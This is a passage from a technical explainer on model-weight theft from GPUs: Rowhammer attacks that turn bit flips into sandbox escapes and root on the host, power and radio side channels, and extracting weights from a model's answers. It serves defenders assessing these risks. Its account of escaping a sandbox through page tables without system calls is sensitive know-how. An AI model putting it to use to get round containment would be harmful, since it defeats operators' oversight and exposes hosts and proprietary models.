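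Unlike a side channel, this kind of flaw can in principle be fixed completely, because the driver, the firmware or the program can overwrite the memory before anyone else uses it. Clearing memory takes time, which is one reason a GPU might not do it automatically. An operator should therefore check whether the GPU's maker has issued a fix and whether it is switched on. A sandbox that restricts file access and system calls does not stop this attack, because the attacker only reads memory that the GPU has given it.

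### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Rowhammer corrupts data instead of reading it. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row regularly, at least once every 32 milliseconds in the GDDR6 memory of many graphics cards. Reading one row many times in quick succession makes the charge in neighbouring rows leak faster. If a cell loses enough charge before its next refresh, its bit flips.

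A single bit flip can ruin a weight. In the common 16-bit format, a weight of 0.5 has the exponent bits 01110. Flipping the first of these bits gives 11110, which changes the weight to 32,768.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on an NVIDIA GPU, an RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory. The attacker has to know which addresses are near each other in the chip, which NVIDIA doesn't publish. According to the project's website, the team inferred this from differences in access time, so the fault attack relied on a side channel. The team then flipped bits in a model's weights, which reduced its accuracy.

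The attack produced only about 16 flips per gigabyte, and error correction handled them. With error correction enabled, an A6000 can repair one wrong bit in each 16 bytes and detect two. NVIDIA recommended this setting in a July 2025 notice, writing that it "mitigates the Rowhammer problem" (quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026).

GPUThor, which the Toronto team published in August 2026, overcame that defence by causing far more bit flips. Memory chips try to detect rows that a program reads unusually often, and refresh the neighbouring rows early. Attackers divert this mechanism by also reading decoy rows. Earlier GPU attacks read each decoy about as often as the rows that cause flips. Lin and colleagues found a way to read the flip-causing rows much more often and still avoid detection.

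| GPU | Flips per gigabyte | Double flips within 16 bytes | Time for the whole attack, error correction off | Attack with error correction on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 1.2 minutes | not tested |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 1.2 minutes | not tested |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 0.6 minutes | not tested |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 1.1 minutes | gained control of the host |

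The flips come from tests of four memory banks on each card, with error correction off. The A5000 also had two triple flips. This kind of error correction can misidentify a triple flip as a single flip and correct it wrongly.

### How a flipped bit becomes a sandbox escape

A bit flip in a page table can do more harm than one in a model's weights, because it can give the attacker control of the whole machine. A page table entry contains the number of a physical page. If one bit of that number flips, the attacker's virtual address leads to a different page. If that page holds another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker can edit the table to reach any part of the GPU's memory.

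The entry also has a field that determines whether the page is in the GPU's memory or the host's. A program on the GPU can change this field to read and write the host's main memory. It can then alter the host kernel's record of the program's privileges and make itself root, the user with full control.

A sandbox can't refuse any of these steps, because it only checks requests. Setting up work on the GPU requires calls to the driver, which the operator has to permit if the program is to use the GPU at all. The repeated reads that exploit a flaw in the memory chips to flip bits run on the GPU itself and make no system calls. The attacker then escapes the sandbox by changing the host's memory directly, without sending the kernel a request it could deny.

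Many machines have another safeguard, the IOMMU, which limits which parts of the host's memory a device can access. The earlier attacks *GDDRHammer* and *GeForge* worked only with the IOMMU disabled, as it is by default on many Ubuntu systems. *GPUBreach*, another attack from 2026, worked even with it enabled.

With error correction on, Lin and colleagues caused 94 errors in the A6000 that the card detected but could not repair, and one triple flip that it repaired wrongly. Such a detected error shuts down every program on the GPU after about 10 milliseconds, and until then the attacker's program can use the corrupted data. Of the 94 errors, 26 altered a page number in a way that let the team take control of the host when the IOMMU was off. The triple flip didn't crash the program and gave the team control even with the IOMMU on.

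Finding suitable flips took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes. The errors occurred about once an hour, and Lin and colleagues estimate that the repeated resets could also make a cloud server unavailable for about five and a half hours a day.

The team ran the attack from an ordinary unprivileged program on a machine with no other tenant, where the GPU places data in memory predictably. A busy inference server on the same card might make the placement harder to predict. They did not run it from a container or a sandbox such as gVisor, which may allow fewer driver functions than the attack needs. It would be unwise for an operator to rely on that restriction without testing it.

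### Which GPUs are affected

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gains root access on all four cards with error correction enabled. The GPUThor paper supports this only for the A6000. The team rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't let them turn error correction on. They also used the rented cards inside virtual machines they controlled, so the results don't show an escape into the provider's systems.

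Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the RTX 3080 Mobile, A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090, A30 or the Ada-generation workstation cards. Some of these GPUs use GDDR6X or HBM2 memory, and others are newer cards with GDDR6. The 3080 Mobile and the A10 belong to the same chip family as the vulnerable cards, so an operator can't tell whether a card is vulnerable from its chip generation alone.

A negative result also applies only to the read patterns the team tried. They think the unaffected cards may have a different defence, which a more sophisticated attack might defeat. Error correction looked sufficient in 2025 because that year's attacks caused so few bit flips.

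GPUThor has not been demonstrated on data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and its successors, which usually run the largest models. The A100 can confine a memory error to the program that triggered it, which should prevent one tenant from crashing another. Lin and colleagues argue that a triple flip would still get past the A100's error correction, but this is an inference from the design. They leave attacks on the newer HBM3 and GDDR7 memories to future work.

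### What this means for a large model's weights

A program that gains control of the host no longer needs a side channel, because it can copy the weights from the GPU's memory or from the disk. The GPUThor experiments stopped at control of the host, but gaining that control is the hard part of stealing a model that runs on an affected card. An exclusion limited to side channels may therefore miss the more serious threat.

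Rowhammer can also act as a side channel. Whether a bit flips depends partly on the data stored nearby, so an attacker who watches its own bits flip can learn something about neighbouring rows. Dizani and colleagues note that *DeepSteal*, by Rakin and colleagues, used Rowhammer to recover part of a model's weights. The Toronto team saw a similar dependence on nearby data in GPU memory and suggested that it might leak information, but left the question open.

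The evidence that attackers can recover a model's architecture is much stronger. Several teams have done it on both GPUs and CPUs, using programs with no special privileges. But their targets were mostly small networks or well-known image classifiers. Mohammadi and colleagues still list threats to transformers, the networks behind large language models, as a direction for future research. An operator should assume that a co-resident program can learn a good deal about a model's structure. The counter, time-slice and AMX attacks give no comparable reason to expect it to read out billions of weights. In the cases Mohammadi and colleagues describe, attackers who recovered weight values from a GPU did so by measuring its radio emissions.

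## What can be learned from power draw and radio emissions

Researchers have recovered weight values from small GPU boards with a probe held next to the chip, and have picked up weaker traces of them with an antenna a metre from a graphics card. These attacks run no code on the target machine, so a software sandbox has nothing to intercept. They require an instrument near the chip, which a sandboxed agent doesn't have. The agent's nearest substitute is a power counter that software can read. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, mention an attack that recovered a model's architecture from such counters, but think the readings may be too coarse to recover weights.

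### Why power draw depends on data

A chip represents each bit as a voltage, high for a one and low for a zero. Changing a bit moves electric charge, which takes energy. Suppose a register, a small store inside the processor that holds one number, contains 0101. Overwriting it with 0100 changes one bit, while overwriting it with 1010 changes all four, so the chip briefly draws more current than in the first case. A changing current produces an electromagnetic field. A small coil next to the chip can pick up this field, and an antenna can pick up part of it from further away.

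Attackers usually predict the power draw with one of two simple counts. The Hamming weight of a number is how many 1s it has in binary, so the weight of 0110 is 2. The Hamming distance between two numbers is how many bits change when one replaces the other. Hamming distance models the physics more closely, but to use it the attacker has to know the register's previous value. If that value was zero, the two counts are the same.

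Neither count predicts the chip's total power draw, because many other circuits are switching at the same time. The attack still works as long as the readings are slightly higher on average when the count is higher.

### Recovering one weight by correlation

Correlation power analysis began as an attack on ciphers. Applied to a model, it tests every plausible value of a weight against the recordings:

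1. The attacker runs the model on many known inputs and records a trace for each. From each trace the attacker takes the reading at the moment when the chip multiplies the input by the secret weight.
2. The attacker guesses a value for the weight, calculates the product for every input, and counts the one-bits in each product.
3. The attacker calculates how closely these counts follow the readings, then repeats the process for every other possible value and keeps the guess with the highest correlation.

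If hᵢ is the predicted count for input i, tᵢ is the reading, and h̄ and t̄ are their averages, the correlation coefficient is

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]

The correlation coefficient ranges from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means the readings rise and fall with the predictions, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated.

In the following example, which uses invented readings, the secret weight is 5 and the attacker considers four candidates. For the input 3 and the guess 5, the product is 15, or 1111 in binary, which has four 1s, so the prediction is 4.

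| Input | Invented reading | Guess 3 | Guess 5 | Guess 7 | Guess 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 19 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 17 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 18 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 11 | 20 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| **Correlation** | | **−0.25** | **0.95** | **0.38** | **0.95** |

The attacker can rule out 3 and 7 but can't tell 5 from 10. Because 10 is double 5, its binary form is the same with a zero added to the end, and doubling any product likewise leaves its number of one-bits unchanged. More traces of the same multiplication would not help. The attacker can tell the two weights apart when the chip adds the product to a nonzero running total. If the total is 3 and the input is 1, a weight of 5 gives 8 (binary 1000, one one-bit), while a weight of 10 gives 13 (binary 1101, three one-bits).

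Six readings are enough here because the invented noise is small. Averaging n readings reduces random noise by a factor of √n, so noise 100 times stronger requires roughly 10,000 times as many readings.

### From one weight to a whole layer

The chip usually adds up a neuron's products in steps, keeping a running total:

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ

After recovering w₁, the attacker can calculate s₁ for every input and use it to test guesses for w₂, and so on through the layer. With the whole layer recovered, the attacker can calculate the inputs to the next one. The attacker can use the same traces for every weight because each trace records the whole computation.

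To use this method, an attacker needs a probe and must know the architecture, the inputs and the order in which the chip adds the products. In *BarraCUDA*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) worked out the order by disassembling NVIDIA's software, whose source code is not public. They then ran models with weights they had chosen to find the points in the trace where each weight affected the signal.

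### Reading the architecture

Recovering the architecture is easier because the attacker only has to tell one layer's pattern from another's, as with the timing traces from a shared GPU.

*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on Google's Edge TPU, a small chip that runs models on devices such as cameras. The researchers used the chip's radio emissions to recover every setting of each model layer, including its type, size and the function it applies to its results, but they did not recover the weights. They report 99.91% accuracy, and their targets included well-known image classifiers such as ResNet-50. Their method builds its reference patterns during the attack, so it doesn't need a classifier trained in advance.

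*Peering Inside the Black-Box*, which Xiao, Feng and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, describes an attack called ModelSpy that recovered complete model architectures by measuring a GPU's emissions from several metres away, even through walls. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* puts the best-case accuracy for the layer structure at 97.6%. The attacker gets a description of the model, not access to the server as the article's title suggests. That description can help someone craft inputs that make the model fail, which is the use Xiao and colleagues have in mind.

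Emissions can also reveal the data a model is processing. In *Leaking at the Edge* (2026), Pankner, Gnad and colleagues recovered inputs from the Edge TPU. For a company that runs a public model on medical images, leaking the images may matter more than having the model stolen.

### Weights from slow chips and small boards

Work on extracting weights goes back to *CSI-NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019), which used radio emissions to recover both the architecture and the weights of small networks. Its targets were microcontrollers running at 20 and 84 MHz, according to the comparison in *BarraCUDA*. A microcontroller carries out one multiplication at a time, so each reading contains comparatively little unrelated activity.

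More recently, *Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, 2026) measured the power draw of the same kind of chip, a 7.37 MHz microcontroller, and recovered all 32 bits of one weight, 1.43. It used a template attack, which first learns from a device under the attacker's control what the signal looks like for each number of one-bits. After recording 50,000 traces with known, random weights, the team needed only 171 traces of the target to recover the weight in 99% of trials.

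A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, so Fillo and colleagues searched in stages. They tested 40,001 evenly spaced values between −2 and 2, refined the best six, and then compared 22,550 exact values around the leading one. The best six included the negative of the true weight, as well as one half, one quarter, one eighth and one sixteenth of the true weight. These are floating-point versions of the tie between 5 and 10 in the example above.

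GPUs are harder targets because they perform many multiplications at once. The first version of *BarraCUDA* attacked the Jetson Nano, an NVIDIA board for robots and other devices, whose GPU runs at 921 MHz. To attack a network with two layers of five weights each, Horváth and colleagues placed a probe between two capacitors beside the chip and processed 15 million traces, collected over 10 days.

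In a later version of the paper, the team attacked the first layers of EfficientNet-B0, a real image-recognition design, but with random weights instead of trained ones. They reported recovering 9,564 parameters from a Jetson Nano using 16-bit numbers, and 316 from the newer Jetson Orin Nano using 8-bit numbers. They had removed the heatsinks and cooled the chips with a fan. NVIDIA rated the vulnerability as low severity and advised users to prevent physical access.

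In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *BarraCUDA*, attacked the GPU's Tensor Cores, which are built for matrix multiplication and which language models depend on heavily. The GPU runs threads in groups of 32, and in the instruction they attacked, one group multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs at once. *BarraCUDA* had predicted the result of a single thread and treated everything else as noise. *Kraken* instead adds up the predicted bit changes for all 16 results.

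Researchers using a probe over an Orin Nano recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. Their paper gives the average number of traces as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. When they combined signals from three moments that depended on the same weight, about 10,000 traces were enough in one example.

*Kraken* compares these figures with the millions of traces in *BarraCUDA*, but the difference is partly due to number formats. With 8-bit weights on the Orin Nano, *BarraCUDA* also needed about 300,000 traces on average. *Kraken*'s improvement is therefore smaller than the comparison suggests, although the Tensor Cores it targets are noisier.

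### An antenna one metre from a graphics card

*Kraken* also describes an attack on Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, running on an unmodified RTX 4090, with an antenna placed 100 cm away behind glass. The GPU's clock produces a steady radio signal at 2,565 MHz, and the data the chip handles slightly changes that signal's strength, much as sound changes the strength of an AM radio broadcast.

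Physicists distinguish the near field, close to a source, from the far field, where the radiation travels as a wave. The usual boundary is

R = 2D² / λ

where D is the size of the source and λ is the wavelength. For a chip 2.5 cm across and a wavelength of 12 cm, R is about 1 cm, which puts the antenna well into the far field. The team cautions that the boundary could lie elsewhere, because other parts of the card may be radiating too.

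The experiment used 4,000 inputs, each recorded 500 times, for a total of 2 million traces. The goal was to recover one weight from each of three matrices, assuming the seven weights before it were already known. That left 5,106 candidates for each weight. The correct value ranked first for one matrix, fifth for another and twelfth for the third.

The experiment therefore identified one weight and narrowed two others to a short list. Horvath and colleagues call it a proof of concept that isn't yet practical. The traces showed the model's general activity much more clearly than its weights. The number of tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer was directly visible because the model makes one pass through its layers for each token.

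| Experiment | Chip | Instrument | Traces | Weights recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fillo and colleagues | 7.37 MHz microcontroller | power measurement on the board | 171, after 50,000 for preparation | 1 |
| *BarraCUDA*, first version | Jetson Nano | probe beside the chip | 15 million | 10, plus 2 constants |
| *BarraCUDA*, later version | Jetson Nano, 16-bit | probe beside the chip | up to 20 million | 9,564 parameters in two layers |
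| *BarraCUDA*, later version | Jetson Orin Nano, 8-bit | probe beside the chip | up to 3 million | 316 parameters |
| *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano, 8-bit | probe at the chip | 100,000 or 300,000 on average | 288 |
| *Kraken* | RTX 4090 | antenna at 100 cm, through glass | 2 million | 1 of 3 attempted |

### Why weights are harder to recover than cipher keys

None of these experiments recovered a complete trained model of realistic size. Horváth and colleagues attributed this to limited resources. They expected the number of traces to stay the same for deeper layers, and thought a well-funded company or state could afford the computation.

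However, Qaiss and colleagues, three of whom worked on both *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken*, simulated an attacker who reads the exact number of changed bits at every step, with no noise. Even this attacker had trouble with deep networks.

| Target | Layers | Secret values | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES, a standard cipher | 1 | 16 key bytes | fewer than 10 for the exact key |
| Small image classifier | 8 | about 550,000 weights | 5,000 for a working copy |
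| VGG-11 | 11 | about 9.7 million weights | 20,000 for a working copy |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | about 11 million weights | more than 200,000 |

Part of the explanation is that wrong guesses are easier to rule out for a cipher key than for a model weight. Designers build ciphers so that changing one bit of the key changes the result unpredictably. A wrong guess at the key therefore predicts the readings poorly, and the attacker can discard it quickly. A model multiplies and adds, so a slightly wrong weight gives a slightly wrong product and predicts the readings nearly as well as the correct weight does.

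Rounding can remove even that small difference. A 16-bit floating-point number has only 10 bits after the leading 1, so the gaps between representable numbers grow with their size. Between 8 and 16, the gap is about 0.0078. Suppose the running total is 8 and the next input is 0.01. A weight of 0.30 would add 0.0030 and a weight of 0.35 would add 0.0035, but both are less than half the gap, so the total stays at 8 either way. An attacker cannot distinguish the two weights by measuring that total and needs other inputs for which the results differ.

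In the simulation, by the second weight in a sum, a weight and its nearest neighbour gave the same running total for about half the inputs. This proportion approached 100% later in the sum, as the totals grew. Some of the small classifier's weights were still wrong even with 150,000 traces.

Later layers are also harder to attack. The attacker needs varied inputs to tell candidates apart, but an image classifier discards detail as it works towards a single label, so the inputs to later layers vary less and many are zero. Random test images make this worse, while pictures like those the model was trained on work better. In networks with random weights, like those in the *BarraCUDA* experiments, the values in later layers grew too large for the number format or shrank towards zero, and the attack failed from the fourth or fifth layer onwards.

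Correlation also cannot distinguish a weight from its negative if none of the layer's inputs is negative. The products then differ only in the sign bit, which changes every prediction by the same amount, and a constant difference does not affect correlation. In the classifier's final layer, reversed signs made the copy consistently misclassify one kind of image. The team could detect and reverse the error with a few labelled examples.

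### What an approximate copy requires

A copied model may work as well as the original even if many of its weights are slightly wrong, whereas a cipher key is useless if one bit is wrong. The team's copy of the small classifier matched the original's accuracy of 84.45% after 5,000 traces, although many of its weights were not exact. Rounding helps the attacker here because it often removes the effect of a small error before the next step. Neurons that set negative results to zero remove other errors.

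The attacker can also improve the method somewhat. A convolutional layer, the usual kind in image classifiers, applies the same weights at many positions in a picture. The team failed to copy VGG-11 when they measured a single fixed position, even with 40,000 traces, but succeeded when they chose, for each weight, the position whose inputs varied most.

An attacker who fails to recover the whole model can still benefit from an incomplete copy. The attacker can tell roughly where the extraction starts to fail, because the best guess no longer stands out from the others. The team kept the layers before that point and trained the rest, which took substantially less training data than starting from nothing.

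The number of traces needed still grew quickly with depth, rising fourfold from the 8-layer classifier to the 11-layer VGG-11. At that rate, ResNet-18 would need about 2 million noise-free traces, which is consistent with the failure at 200,000. Extending the trend to a language model would be much more speculative, because Qaiss and colleagues simulated only image classifiers and a language model might preserve more variety in its later layers.

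### The effect of noise

Adding noise with a standard deviation of 4 one-bits raised the number of traces needed for a working copy of the small classifier from 5,000 to about 200,000. At a standard deviation of 8, the attack needed about 400,000 traces, and at 16, even 800,000 were not enough.

The team estimated a realistic noise level by adjusting the noise in their simulation until the results resembled those of *BarraCUDA*. The best match was a standard deviation of 850. The number of one-bits in a random 16-bit number has a standard deviation of 2, so the noise is 425 times as large as the signal. An attacker would have to average about 180,000 readings of the same operation to make the two equal.

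At this level, with 12.24 million simulated traces of a trained EfficientNet-B0, the attack recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights exactly and 1.74% of the second layer's. In the simulation that matched *BarraCUDA*, it had recovered about 86% and 76%, but that simulation used random weights and inputs and gave the attacker the correct earlier values at each step. All of these conditions changed together, so it isn't possible to tell from these results how much each one contributed to the drop.

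### Testing the argument against the successful attacks

The template attack recovered a floating-point weight exactly. Rounding did not prevent this because the attack targeted the first multiplication in the network, where there is no earlier total in which a small product could be lost. In the simulation, the first layer was also the easiest to recover, and relatively few traces were enough to recover it exactly.

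The two also agree on noise. On the microcontroller, Fillo and colleagues measured noise two to three times as large as the effect of a single one-bit. Going from 2.5, the midpoint of that range, to 850 makes the noise 340 times stronger. By the square rule, that multiplies the number of traces by about 116,000, turning 171 traces into roughly 20 million, the upper limit in *BarraCUDA*. This is only a rough check because the methods are so different, but it suggests that noise explains most of the difference between the microcontroller and the GPU.

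*Kraken* is a better test because it improves the method itself. If the 16 results it adds up vary independently, their sum varies four times as much as one result, which is equivalent to reducing the noise from 850 to about 210. The simulated attack on the small classifier failed at a noise level of 16, which is still far lower. Combining signals from several moments further reduces the number of traces needed, but the published results for this are for individual weights in a first layer.

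The near-field experiment in *Kraken* also avoids both main difficulties, because it used 8-bit whole numbers, which the chip adds without rounding, and stopped after the first layer. Qaiss and colleagues acknowledge that integer models may be easier to attack and leave the question to later work. Their objection about rounding may also be weaker for some language models. In the Llama experiment, the weights were 16-bit numbers but the GPU kept its running totals in 32 bits, so rounding should erase far fewer small differences.

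The problem of depth remains, since no experiment on real hardware has gone beyond the second layer. It's reasonable to conclude that an attacker with a probe can recover early weights from a small GPU. No experiment yet supports the claim that the same approach would recover a complete large model, and the best available simulation suggests it would not.

### What changes on an inference server

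**Batching.** A server usually processes several users' requests together. On the Orin Nano, increasing the batch size from 1 to 16 raised the number of traces needed only from 300,000 to 500,000, because the device could run only a limited number of threads at once. But the *Kraken* leakage tests on the RTX 4090 filled each batch with copies of one input. On a shared server, attackers know only their own requests, and the other users' requests add noise they can't predict.

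The Jetson Nano's GPU has one processor, and the Orin Nano's has eight working ones. Horváth and colleagues suggest that an attacker on a data-centre GPU could need several probes recording in parallel to cover all its processors. If the operator has split the model across several GPUs, the attacker needs access to each one, since each holds a different part of the weights.

Analysing the 200,000 simulated traces of ResNet-18 cost more than $5,000 in computing. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of weights, the same analysis would cost about $9,000 for an adapter with 20 million weights, so computing cost alone would not protect an adapter. For a model with a trillion weights, it would cost about $450 million. Neither estimate includes the extra traces needed for deeper models or noisier measurements.

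**Low-precision formats.** Storing weights in 8 bits leaves only 256 candidates for each one, but the chip may then combine several weights in one instruction. If it combines four, the attacker faces about 4.3 billion combinations. The researchers avoided this in their experiments by setting three of the four inputs to zero. Low precision can also give an attacker information before any measurement, because conversion often scales each block of weights so that the largest one takes the highest or lowest available value. An attacker who knows the method knows that every block contains such a value, but not where.

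A language model converts a user's words into fixed lists of numbers before the first layer, so an attacker who chooses the words still can't set individual inputs to zero. Horvath and colleagues calculate that an attacker who can't do this, and who doesn't know the neighbouring weights, might have to test up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) combinations for each weight. This search also requires holding the other inputs constant, which they describe as difficult in practice. If the target is an adapter on a public base model, the attacker can look up the numbers for each word. In a proprietary model, the conversion table is also secret, so the attacker may not know the inputs that the method requires.

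All of the weight-recovery experiments used microcontrollers, small boards or a consumer graphics card. A data centre adds obstacles such as heatsinks, metal cases, neighbouring machines and locked doors. Pankner and colleagues regard attacks that require physical access as a risk for devices in the field but not for data centres. ModelSpy weakens that assumption for attacks that recover a model's architecture, since an antenna in the next room may be enough. To recover weights, the attacker would still have to record for a long time. *BarraCUDA* collected about 17 traces a second, and at that rate the 2 million traces in the *Kraken* antenna experiment would take about 32 hours. The attacker would have to keep sending known inputs to the same GPU throughout.

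Qaiss and colleagues doubt that better instruments and more traces will be enough to recover a full model, and call for new techniques. One they cite, from Coqueret and colleagues (2026), needs much less from the physical measurement. It uses radio emissions only to learn whether individual neurons are active, then combines this with an analysis of the model's answers to work out the weights.

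## What can be extracted from a model's answers

An attacker who queries a model can try to recover its weights or copy its behaviour. Researchers have recovered nearly all the weights of small networks with a simple structure, but only a single layer from commercial language models. A copy of a model's behaviour contains none of the original weights, yet AI developers report that competitors have collected many millions of answers from their models to make such copies.

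### How bends in the answers reveal weights

Many networks pass each neuron's result through a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is therefore on for some inputs and off for others. As long as no neuron switches, the network only multiplies and adds, so its output changes at a constant rate as the input moves along a straight line. When a neuron switches, the rate changes and the graph of the output bends. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treated recovering a network as a geometry problem of finding the position and angle of the boundary between each neuron's on and off inputs.

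Take a network with two inputs and one neuron:

y = 5 × ReLU(2x₁ + 4x₂ − 6) + 1

The attacker sets x₂ to 0 and varies x₁. At x₁ = 0 the answer is 1, and small changes to x₁ don't affect it. At x₁ = 5 the answer is 21 and rises by 10 per unit. Straight lines through these two points with these slopes meet at x₁ = 3, where both equal 1. The attacker queries that point, gets 1, and has found the bend. A different answer would mean there are several bends in the interval, and the attacker would split it and try again. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) describes a search of this kind.

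Just past the bend, raising x₂ makes the answer rise by 20 per unit, so the second weight is twice the first. The neuron switches at x₁ = 3 when x₂ is 0, so the constant is −3 times the first weight. The attacker can now write

y = 10 × ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 3) + 1

The numbers differ from the original ones, but the two formulas give the same output for every input, because doubling the multiplier outside the ReLU cancels out halving everything inside it. The attacker can't determine the original scale from the model's answers, but doesn't need it to reproduce them.

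In this example the flat stretch shows on which side of the bend the neuron is off. With many neurons, the others keep the output sloping on both sides, so the attacker sees only the change in slope. That change is the same for a neuron and for its mirror image with all signs reversed, so the attacker has to work out each neuron's sign separately. Trying every combination takes 65,536 attempts for a layer of 16 neurons and about 10³⁰ for a layer of 100. Later attacks found the signs more efficiently, and the radio measurements by Coqueret and colleagues can also help find them.

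### Deeper networks and labels without numbers

In a network with several layers, the attacker finds bends from all of them mixed together. *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) explains that the attacker does not at first know which neuron caused a bend or which layer that neuron is in. Neurons in the first layer switch along straight boundaries, while a later neuron's boundary changes direction wherever an earlier neuron switches. The attacker uses differences like this to identify the first layer, then works through the network layer by layer, as in the attacks on power draw.

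A neuron that is off outputs zero, which hides every weight connected to it. According to *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026), attackers therefore collect several bends of the same neuron, each with different earlier neurons switched on, and combine them to recover its weights. The paper adapts the grouping of bends to defeat a defence that the model's developer adds during training.

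These attacks require the model to return precise numbers. Some services return only a label, such as "cat", which gives attackers no slope to measure. Attackers then look for inputs at which two labels tie. The boundary between the labels also bends where a neuron switches, so it reveals similar information, but finding it takes more queries. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues described a method for this setting that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size instead of doubling with each added neuron. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) questioned that claim in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*

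*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports complete extractions from labels alone. The targets had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and classified small images from the standard MNIST and FMNIST collections. The attack recovered every neuron except those that never or rarely switch. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 inputs, but the inputs were random numbers, so this doesn't directly show how often they would agree on real images. With one input for each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, the network with six hidden layers would have about 14,000 weights, less than a thousandth of the 20 million in the adapter from the earlier examples.

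Other work from 2026 drops some of the usual assumptions. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) does not require prior knowledge of the architecture. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) removes the same requirement for convolutional networks, and cites work by Asselineau and colleagues on functions other than ReLU. The access available in an experiment matters as much as the type of network. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them, but their experiments had access to the target's internal values and even its parameters, which an outsider querying a service would not have.

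### Why this does not work on language models

Production language models are "orders-of-magnitude larger" than the networks that earlier attacks had extracted, according to Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They also list four obstacles that have nothing to do with size:

- A language model takes tokens as input. An attacker can replace one word with another but can't raise a word by 0.001 to measure a slope.
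- Most language models use smoother functions than ReLU, so there are no sharp bends to find.
- Attention, which combines information from different words, and several other components have no counterpart in the networks that the attacks can handle.
- The service returns numbers of limited precision.

The attack depends on precise answers. In the toy network, moving x₁ by 0.001 past the bend changes the answer by 0.01, so a service that rounds to one decimal place may return the same number before and after the step. The attacker could take bigger steps in the toy network, but in a large one another neuron would soon switch and spoil the measurement.

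The 2026 work on other functions partly addresses one of these obstacles. The others would still apply to a language model, so cryptanalytic extraction is currently of little concern to the owner of a large model. It is a greater concern for the owner of a small classifier that returns precise scores.

### Recovering the last layer of a language model

Carlini and colleagues started from the other end of the model. For each prompt, a language model calculates a list of d numbers, its hidden vector h, where d is the model's width. The last layer multiplies this by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

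z = W·h

The result z holds one score, or logit, for each possible next token, and the model turns these scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the width d. Meta's LLaMA 65B, for example, has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

Suppose the attacker sends n prompts and puts the resulting score vectors side by side in a matrix Q. Then Q = W·H, where H contains the n hidden vectors, and

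rank(Q) ≤ d

The rank of Q is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a combination of the others. Each column has one number per token, but every column is a combination of the same d columns of W. The rank therefore stops growing at d, however many score vectors the attacker collects.

Here is a model with d = 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens:

| Token | Secret row of W | Score, prompt 1 | Score, prompt 2 | Score, prompt 3 |
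|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The hidden vectors, also secret, are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0). The attacker sees only the scores, but can check that in every row the third score is twice the second minus the first. The score matrix therefore has rank 2, so the attacker learns that the model's width is 2.

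The first two columns of scores also serve as a disguised copy of W. If W̃ is the matrix made of these two columns, then

W̃ = W·G, with G = (1 3; 2 1)

where the semicolon separates the rows of G. For token D, for example, (2, −1) multiplied by G gives (0, 5). Relations between tokens survive the disguise: the row for C is the sum of the rows for A and B in both versions. But the attacker doesn't know G, and the scores can't reveal it. A model with the matrix W·G and the hidden vectors G⁻¹·h would produce exactly the same scores, because G and G⁻¹ cancel out.

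A developer who has trained only the last layer of a public model has less protection. Anyone can run the public part and calculate h, so there is no unknown G. In the example, an attacker who knows the hidden vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1) can solve for token D's two weights a and b:

a + 2b = 0 and 3a + b = 5

This gives a = 2 and b = −1, the original weights. Carlini and colleagues cite Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2021), who extracted a private final layer from a model whose other layers were public.

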